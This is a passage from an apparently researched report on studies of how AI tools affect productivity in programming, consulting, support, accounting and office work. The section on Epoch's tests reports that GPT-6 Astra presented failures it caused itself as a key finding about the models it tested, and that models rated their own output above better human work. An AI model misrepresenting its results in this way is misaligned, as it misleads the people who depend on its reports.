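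Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five. It saves 25 per cent across all ten, but if the developer holds back the first five, the experiment will show no saving.

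The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Its argument that the estimates are too low is convincing, but the data cannot show by how much. Developers' refusal to give up a tool also doesn't prove that it saves time, since many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

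Some of the same bias may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended work on new projects, where AI might have helped more. This is one person's account, but it suggests the trial may have overestimated the slowdown, which it put at 19 per cent, even for the tools of early 2025.

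### A test of workload fit

The second experiment also allows a rough test of whether AI helps most on the tasks that suit it. Before each coin flip, developers again forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. A large predicted saving means a developer who knew the project thought AI could do the task, even after allowing for the time needed to explain it and check the result.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used these forecasts to divide the tasks into two groups. AI cut the time taken by about 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, by 5 per cent on the others, and by 6 per cent overall. Developers may therefore be able to choose the right tasks for AI even if they misjudge how much time it will save.

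This result is in the expected direction but is only weak evidence for workload fit. TFD gave no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour threshold after trying several and finding that higher ones tended to produce larger differences. The threshold also favours long tasks. A ten-hour job on which AI might save 15 per cent counts as a good candidate, while a 50-minute job that AI could do in five minutes does not. A fairer test would set the threshold in advance and base it on the predicted percentage saving.

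TFD also gives a rough estimate of the overall saving with the missing tasks and developers included. If half were missing, and they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the saving would be about 20 per cent. These assumptions were meant to produce a high figure, so the estimate indicates how much the missing work could matter but can't replace data on it.

### Task type

Comparing many studies shows more clearly how much the type of task affects the result. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 results from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. To put measures such as hours saved and extra code changes on a common scale, it converts each result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between the groups with and without AI divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely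 individual results vary.

The average effect was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, an average result with AI would beat about 63 per cent of results without it. But the effect differed greatly between settings:

| Setting | Number of results | Average effect (g) | Share of results without AI that the average result with AI would beat |
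|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Company | 4 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | 50% |

Only the laboratory average was clearly different from zero. Setting accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation between studies. None of the other five characteristics that Maier and colleagues tested had a statistically significant effect.

Laboratory exercises probably do suit AI better than real work does, but the laboratory studies also differed in other ways. Maier and colleagues rated all seven, including Peng's, as having a high risk of bias. (They gave the Cui experiments the same rating and had "some concerns" about METR's first trial.) All seven laboratory studies measured time, while four of the five open-source results counted commits, which are saved sets of code changes. Some of the difference between settings may therefore come from weaker methods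 or different measures. Across all settings, the studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

Wittig and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by collecting the factors that researchers had used to explain their productivity results. They found 44 factors in 15 of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, and nearly half appeared only in METR's 2025 paper. Four papers discussed the complexity of the task or project, and the evidence generally suggested that AI helped less as complexity rose. So the claim that AI helps more with simple, self-contained coding than with complex work holds up fairly well, but companies cannot expect the laboratory gains in their own projects.

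### Developer experience

There is reasonable support for the common claim that junior developers gain from AI, but less support for the claim that senior developers don't. Peng and Cui both found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Wittig and colleagues saw the same tendency across the papers that discussed experience. Maier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between students, experienced developers and mixed groups, but with only 16 results they could easily have missed one.

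It is much less clear which developers gain. In the papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, senior developers variously gained less than juniors, showed no significant effect, became less productive or were the only ones to benefit. METR's returning developers were all experienced, and its best estimate was that AI saved them a sizeable amount of time in late 2025. Skill with the tool may matter as well as programming skill, since prior experience with AI was mostly associated with better results in the four papers that considered it.

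Even if a coding tool helps juniors, it may create work for their colleagues. Lobentanzer argues that a senior developer can spot a flawed suggestion quickly, while a junior may accept it or spend a long time checking it. A trial that counts only the junior's finished tasks doesn't measure the time someone else later spends finding the flaw.

### Familiarity with the code

METR's first trial is the main source for the idea that AI helps least when developers already know the code. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best, and several said their experience left little for the tool to add. This makes sense, because someone who already knows which line to change may need longer to explain the problem than to fix it. But these results come from subgroups of a small sample, and Becker and colleagues advised against putting much weight on any one such comparison.

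The second experiment adds little support for familiarity as the explanation for METR's first result. Many of the new recruits worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI should have helped more, yet their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The estimates are uncertain enough that the new recruits may have saved more than the returning developers, and the two groups may have withheld different tasks. The explanation remains plausible, but no trial has properly tested it. Company work records give better evidence on the related difference between new and legacy code.

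### Comparing one model with another

Maier and colleagues found that the average effect stayed much the same as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, even though better models ought to increase the gains. They suggest that the models' raw ability may not be the main influence on productivity. However, their data provide little evidence about current tools, because their search ended in December 2025, many of the studies tested early versions of Copilot, and a running average changes slowly when a few new results are added to many old ones.

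METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late 2026) directly tested the effect of a better model by randomly assigning participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Because everyone used AI, the trial avoided the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

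The choice of model mattered a great deal on that task. The pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with programming without AI, because nobody worked that way. Giving everyone the same task prevented participants from withholding work, but the task had the same weakness as those in the early trials. Participants could see at once whether a change had worked, because a program's running time is easy to measure, whereas developers can seldom check a change to an undocumented billing system so quickly.

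## Trials in analysis, customer support and office work

Few office tasks have a measure as convenient as a program's running time. A market analysis or a reply to a customer can look finished and still be wrong, and someone has to read it closely to find out. Researchers running trials outside programming have therefore used different measures: correct answers, closed cases, hours spent in an email program and workers' own estimates of time saved.

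### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of an analysis assistant. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

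Some of the consultants had to come up with a new product and plan its launch, a job split into 18 tasks. According to the summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality. The quality gain was about 0.96 standard deviations, larger than the average gain in laboratory studies of programmers.

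The other consultants had a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it meant comparing a spreadsheet with interviews, because neither gave the answer alone. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants got the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, the shares were 60.0 and 70.6 per cent, so even consultants who had the introduction to prompting did worse than those without AI. For every 100 consultants, about 19 more gave the fictional client the wrong recommendation with GPT-4 than without it.

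The consultants were skilled and the problems were of a familiar kind, but many still accepted a bad answer. The creative task suited GPT-4 because the model could do it and weak product ideas are easy to discard. In the business case, checking the answer properly meant redoing the analysis, which removed most of the reason for using the tool. The experiment can't show how much of a consultant's normal work resembles either task, because the researchers picked one that GPT-4 could do and one that it couldn't.

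*Organization Science* published the paper only in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026), so a recent citation may still describe a model from 2023. Ethan Mollick, one of the original researchers, has since tried much newer models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts no longer explain where it does so. If so, consultants today would make fewer of the mistakes seen in 2023 but might find the remaining ones harder to anticipate.

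### Customer support

Customer support suits AI better than most analysis does. The same problems recur, old conversations supply much of the context, and a customer whose problem persists will usually say so. Replying to customers also makes up most of the job.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company whose support agents answered technical questions by text chat. The AI assistant suggested replies, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The published version of the study covers 5,172 agents and finds that those with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues an hour. (An earlier version gave 14 per cent for 5,179 agents, and both sets of numbers are still in circulation.)

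The company introduced the assistant in stages and did not choose agents at random. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls this a staggered deployment. It allows a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among agents who have received the tool with the change over the same period among those who have not. If both groups improve by 5 per cent because the product has become easier to support, the method excludes that improvement from the estimated effect of AI. But the estimate can still mislead if managers gave the tool first to teams that were about to improve anyway. The evidence is good, though weaker than evidence from a randomised trial of the same size.

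New and less skilled agents gained most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that cites the earlier version, reports no significant benefit for the most skilled or experienced agents. This makes sense because an assistant trained on thousands of old chats can show new agents what a good agent would write, which good agents already know.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. It divides customer support agents into five groups, apparently ranked from weakest to strongest. Using AI cut response times by about 12 per cent in the first group but lengthened them by about 9 per cent in the fifth. Customers of the fifth group were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to contact support again within ten minutes. The delay was clearest when these agents confirmed that the customer was satisfied. AI hardly changed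 how quickly they diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution, so time spent reading poor suggestions is not an obvious explanation. A company that gives the tool to every agent may improve its average performance while making its best agents worse.

Gains for individual agents can reach customers more directly in customer support than in software development, because a resolved chat needs no reviewer, test or release. Customers may even gain more than the agents do. Suppose the agent in the simple queue described earlier is busy 90 per cent of the time, so that a customer's average time in the system is ten times the length of a chat. If the agent becomes 15 per cent faster and the number of customers stays the same, that average drops to four times the original chat length. A real support centre has many agents sharing the work, so its numbers would differ, but a busy centre could still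 cut waiting times by far more than 15 per cent.

Faster work by support agents does not increase the number of customers who need help. Customers wait less, but the company saves money only if it then employs fewer agents or gives them other useful work.

### Accounting

Bookkeeping has some of the same advantages. The records supply most of the context, many transactions are routine, and accountants can check totals against bank statements. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie (2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who didn't, and had moved about 8.5 per cent of their time from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. AI use was also associated with ledgers that were 12 per cent more detailed and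 monthly accounts that closed 7.5 days sooner.

The last result is unusually useful because the monthly close is a finished product that the client receives, rather than an intermediate step. It also helps address the common worry that people work faster by recording less.

But Choi and Xie did not assign AI at random, and accountants with many clients have more reason to look for a tool that saves time. The study is good evidence that AI use is associated with higher output in bookkeeping, but much weaker evidence that starting to use AI would let an accountant take on 55 per cent more clients.

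### Email, meetings and documents

Most office workers read email, attend meetings and write documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot) is an assistant for all three tasks that works inside Outlook, Teams and Word. It can draft and summarise text, and search the emails, chats and files that a worker has permission to see.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyses a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Each firm gave some of its AI licences to randomly chosen volunteers, and the volunteers who received none served as the comparison group. Microsoft worked with the firms to run the experiment and has an interest in the result, but the measurements come from software logs rather than workers' impressions.

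| Weekly measure | Average before | Change with access to Copilot | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in Outlook | 11.7 | −1.3 | yes |
| Hours in Outlook outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | yes |
| Hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | yes |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | no |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | no |
| Documents completed, among regular Word users | 0.76 | +0.03 | no |

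The saving of 1.3 hours is the average for everyone offered Copilot. Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent of their email time. They divide the average saving by the extra share of workers who became regular users, about 36 per cent. This assumes that access made no difference to anyone else, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved some time. The two-hour saving in the abstract is for a broader group, the 80 per cent who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment.

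Workers therefore spent less time on email while replying to about as many conversations. Time in meetings did not fall similarly, even though workers used Copilot most in Teams. The estimate for meetings is precise enough to rule out an average saving of more than about a minute a week. The document result is much less certain, with a confidence interval from about 2 per cent fewer completed documents to 10 per cent more, so Copilot could have raised document output noticeably.

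Dillon and colleagues offer coordination as the main explanation. A worker can decide alone to skim a summary instead of reading a long email chain, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree, and most colleagues of the workers with Copilot did not have it. Workers with access did join meetings late or leave early slightly more often, which they could do without anyone else's agreement.

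Another possibility is that meetings improved, so people found more to do in them. If Copilot takes the notes, a team may decide to draft a plan together instead of sending versions around afterwards. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, suggests that workers are as likely to respond this way as to cut back on meetings. If so, we might expect the kinds of meeting to change, but Dillon and colleagues saw few signs of that.

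They also tested the coordination explanation by comparing workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot to workers who had fewer. If coordination was the obstacle, the first group should have changed their meetings more, but there was no significant difference. The test was weak because even in the first group only 37 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and the groups often differed by only one colleague with Copilot.

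One result does not fit this explanation well. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25 per cent, or three days, sooner, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps the main author keep up with other people's edits, which again needs nobody's agreement. It may therefore matter less whether work is shared than whether one person can use the tool on their own part of it without asking everyone else to work differently.

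The practical lesson for managers is to give licences to whole teams and change a meeting or an approval step at the same time. No team in this experiment tried that, so the experiment doesn't prove it would work.

### Minutes saved and output gained

The British government has run some of the largest trials of Copilot, and the results of two appear to conflict. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a pilot with 1,000 licences at about the same time and found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity.

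The trials can both be right because they measured different things. The larger one relied on users' own estimates of the time they had saved and had no comparison group. METR's first trial showed that people estimate this poorly. As a rough check, access to Copilot in the Copilot experiment cut logged email time by about 16 minutes a day, and by perhaps 43 for regular users, so a claim of 26 minutes is not absurd. It could still be far off for civil servants, who do different work.

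The Department for Business and Trade also watched small groups of users and non-users do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. In Excel, they analysed data more slowly and less accurately than non-users, even though staff in the department's diary study had reported saving time on data analysis. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the consultant experiment. Copilot did well on short text that people can check by reading, but badly on analysis they can check only by redoing it.

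Measuring productivity was not the department's main aim, and it collected limited data on it. Its finding therefore reflects a lack of good evidence, and newspapers that reported it as proof that Copilot does nothing overstated it.

Even if staff do save the full 26 minutes a day, the government may not get more done. Across 20,000 people, the saving adds up to about 8,700 hours a day, or the working time of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. No department could employ 1,200 fewer people as a result, because the time is saved a few minutes at a time across 20,000 jobs. A caseworker who takes three hours to decide an application would need seven working days to save enough time for one more decision, and only if the minutes could be combined into a usable block. If applications then wait two weeks for a lawyer, people outside the department will not notice a difference.

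Workers may also use the time saved in valuable ways that output measures don't capture. In the Copilot experiment, they did less email in the evening and had longer stretches without interruption. An employer might well think that worth paying for, but it is a different benefit from more decisions or lower costs, and multiplying minutes saved by wages doesn't distinguish between them. A better pilot would compare teams with and without the tool on something the public or a customer receives, such as the number of applications decided or the days each one takes.

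### Current models working alone

All of these tools are old by the standards of late 2026, and most of them only assisted a person who stayed in charge of the work. Newer tests often give an AI agent the whole job. They can't measure how much faster AI makes a worker, but they do show which tasks an organisation could hand over.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested AI models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, in October. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Staff then marked the results against the standards they apply to each other's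 work.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it, much as the consultants believed GPT-4. In a design task, Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow.

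Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chooses a model from benchmark tables might therefore choose badly for its own work. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, a fairly well-defined job of collecting and working through evidence. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

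The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for any organisation that hopes to save on checking by having a model mark its own work.

The test is small, and Epoch set the standards itself. Allowing only one attempt is also stricter than normal office practice, where a new employee shows someone a draft and gets comments. A model that meets 82 per cent of the requirements could save a lot of time if a colleague can quickly see what is missing, but very little if finding the gaps means repeating the research.

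The Center for AI Safety uses a similar standard on a wider range of jobs. Its Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index began. Many of the projects involve design or 3D modelling, so the figure is a poor guide to analysis. It does show that the set of jobs an organisation can hand over is growing quickly, though many jobs still need a person.

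Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now automates part of that step in its daily work. The task had clear instructions, and anyone could check the chart by looking at it.

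## Work records from many firms: from written code to released software

Most trials end when someone finishes a task, so they can't show whether faster coding leads to more software. Software teams leave detailed records of what happens next. GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, logs when a developer saves a change, submits it for review and publishes a new version. Two large studies have used records like these to track the effect of AI from writing code towards releasing it, and in both the effect is much smaller at the later stages.

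### Following 100,000 developers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's private data on who used GitHub Copilot. They compared three kinds of tool: autocomplete, the original form of Copilot; interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work while the developer watches and approves changes; and autonomous agents, which work alone and then submit a pull request.

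Nobody assigned these tools at random, and developers may well try a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and submitted a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. For example, the match for someone who adopted Claude Code in the first week of June 2025 was active in the first week of June 2024. The study compares how each person's output changed over the following 30 weeks.

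Comparing across a one-year gap helps because, by 2025, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. Comparing adopters with them would have made the tools look less useful than they were. The drawback is that any other change in public coding between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. If busy periods were producing false productivity gains in the analysis, people who took up these tools would also seem to become permanently more productive. Both groups did far more work in the first week. After that, GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect, while Docker users settled at 23 per cent more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker,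 so Demirer and colleagues treat 23 per cent as the most that busy periods could add. Users of interactive agents settled at 109 per cent more commits, far too many for busy periods to explain. The check is less reassuring for autocomplete because its estimate of 36 per cent is closer to that limit, although it is also not far from the 26 per cent found in the Copilot field experiments.

| Change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative effect |
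|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column contains the paper's headline figures: 180 per cent more commits, 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. These are the sums of the other columns, which describe different people and, in the case of autocomplete, a different year. Nobody observed a typical developer gaining 180 per cent. A company that wants to know what interactive agents do should use their own column, where 741 per cent more lines of code ended in 20 per cent more releases. (Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written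 article, gives cumulative figures of 240, 80 and 30 per cent for more than 500,000 developers, perhaps from a later version of the paper.)

The percentages are also averages across developers, so they do not measure the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. This matters because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active quarter, who write most of the code. Weighting each quarter by its usual output gives a rise in total commits of roughly 70 per cent.

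The release figures cover only about 12 per cent of the agent users, far fewer than the other figures do, because a percentage change can't be calculated for anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption. The developers who remain are probably more active than most, and more active developers gain less, so the difference in sample could explain part of the fall from 109 per cent to 20 per cent. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since even the most active quarter raised their commits by 62 per cent.

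Results also varied by product. Releases rose by 29 per cent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent, although the Copilot estimate is very imprecise. The study can't show whether this is because Claude Code was the better tool or because it attracted better programmers.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results to estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort. They applied the production function described earlier to each stage in turn, so that the files a developer produces are an input to commits, commits are an input to pull requests, and so on. Autocomplete suits this estimate because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the earlier ones.

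Starting from the 228 per cent rise in lines, the researchers looked for two numbers that would best reproduce the gains at the five later stages. One was the elasticity. The other was the weight of the previous stage's output relative to human effort. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75. If G is a stage's output divided by its level before AI, then at the next stage:

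next G = (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

G is 3.28 for lines of code. The formula turns this into 1.54 for files, a gain of 54 per cent, and then 1.30 for commits.

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Gain from the formula | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The fit is decent, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results, and Demirer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They assume that the elasticity is the same at every stage and that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. The line counts they start from are also questionable. Before adoption, the autocomplete users changed an average of 42,000 lines a week, which is more than anyone types, so the counts probably include copied files and code generated by other programs.

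With these values, the formula predicts that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5 per cent if the stages after coding stayed the same. Interactive agents raised releases by about 20 per cent, so they probably also help with those later stages, for example by documenting a change or summarising it for the reviewer. An elasticity estimated from 2022 autocomplete is therefore a poor basis for predicting the most that today's agents could add.

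### New apps and their users

Because released software may still have no users, Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell for years to 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though this growth began in 2024, before coding agents were common. The number of new products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

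In the three stores with usage data, the apps released in a given month together got no more use in their first three months than those released in earlier months. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before.

Demirer and colleagues go further and treat the growing share of unpopular apps as evidence that users are not finding apps that suit them better, but the share alone doesn't show this. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps find an audience than before. The flat total is better evidence, but it hardly applies to software that companies write for their own staff or existing customers, who don't have to discover it in a store.

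Such companies mostly keep their code private, and this study covers only public code. When Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, public activity identified 24 per cent of the people using autonomous agents, although it captured 73 per cent of those people's use. The results may therefore describe the developers in the study fairly well but be a poor guide to a bank, where a release can need approval from several departments.

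### Inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied code that companies keep private. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and records from Jira, a program for managing tasks. A Jira issue is one piece of work, such as adding a second delivery address to an online shop, and counts as resolved once the code is in live use. An epic is a complete feature or project.

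Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet, using a staggered difference-in-differences method like the one in the customer support study. They think it plausible that the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that may be unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

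Coding assistants made little difference. Lines of code rose by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These gains are much smaller than those of the GitHub developers, at least partly because they are averages for whole firms, including staff who never opened the tool.

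The number of resolved issues and epics rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase could have been due to chance. The data did rule out a rise in output of more than 12 per cent. Many people have since cited the study as showing that coding agents produce more code but not more software.

That summary is now out of date. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results:

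| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, and no more than +12% | +14%, of borderline significance |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the old upper limit. Better agents, more time and the change in the sample could each have contributed. The current evidence suggests that agents probably help the average firm deliver more, but that finished work grows less than half as much as pull requests do. Some of the hundreds of firms may have gained a lot and others nothing, which an average would not show.

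### Review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute most of the loss to code review. According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56 per cent in the November data. Pull requests waited 60 per cent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 59 per cent longer. Firms put an estimated 23 per cent less labour into coding and 43 per cent more into review, but this wasn't enough to stop the delays.

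The longer reviews suggest that volume is only part of the problem. If developers were only submitting more of the same kind of code, each pull request would wait longer for review but take no longer to read. Pipeline Mag reports that pull requests in the August data were no larger than before, but the share that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 to about 25 per cent. AI-written code may need more correction, and reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company had begun to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

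If the problem is volume, more reviewers should help, but if the drafts are worse, it may be cheaper to improve them before anyone submits them. Hiring is slow to help in either case, because most reviews need someone who knows the code. In the November data, such people did 83 per cent of reviews. About 79 per cent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

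Chen and Stratton also used a model to project output to 2031. Output rises by 58 per cent and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, and rises by 341 per cent if review speeds up as fast as coding. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts that a company should budget around, but they show how much the gain could depend on review, which most AI purchases don't target.

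### Employment

A firm that can't deliver much more might still save money by employing fewer developers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper on firms that use GitHub Copilot, explains that employment could move either way, because each piece of software needs less labour but firms may respond by producing more software.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment in the August data. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total workforce. Their estimate for engineers was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so the average firm could have cut one engineer in ten without the researchers detecting it. Still, they found no sign of savings large enough to make up for the missing output.

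### Other explanations for the gap

Besides review, firms' choice of when to adopt AI could help explain why so much code leads to so little finished work. If firms that were about to expand adopted sooner, the gains would be exaggerated at every stage, since an expanding firm should deliver more as well as write more, and this would not easily produce a gap between stages. If firms instead turned to agents because their projects were falling behind, deliveries might have dropped without AI, and a flat result would hide a real benefit. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better organised than most, so the results may be too favourable for an ordinary company.

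Delay is harder to dismiss, because code takes time to become a release and the effect on releases in the GitHub study built up gradually. The rise in resolved issues between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper is equally consistent with delay and with better tools. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits fell from its early peak, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, showed no later rise. Better models therefore seem to explain more of the growth in coding gains than practice does. Use has also grown. Agents started more than 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas,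 2026).

Developers might also be taking on larger pieces of work, in which case a count of issues would understate what they deliver. Jellyfish raised this possibility when discussing an early version of Chen and Stratton's results, noting that AI-assisted pull requests in its own research contained 18 per cent more code. Chen and Stratton tested it by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average prediction did not change after firms adopted AI. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, although the predictions could miss work that developers add while resolving an issue, such as extra tests.

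Unmeasured changes in quality could make the true gain larger or smaller. Woodruff found no significant change in bug reports per developer, but bug reports are a rough measure, and the paper has no data on outages. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, with 228 others as a comparison group. The agent users wrote 77 per cent longer descriptions of their pull requests and tested their code slightly more. An issue count would not capture either improvement. Reviews became quicker and more lenient, but this also happened in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause. Chen and Stratton saw the opposite trend in companies, which is another sign that public projects are an uncertain guide to private ones. Neither study would detect code that works today but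 is hard to change in two years.

### Expertise

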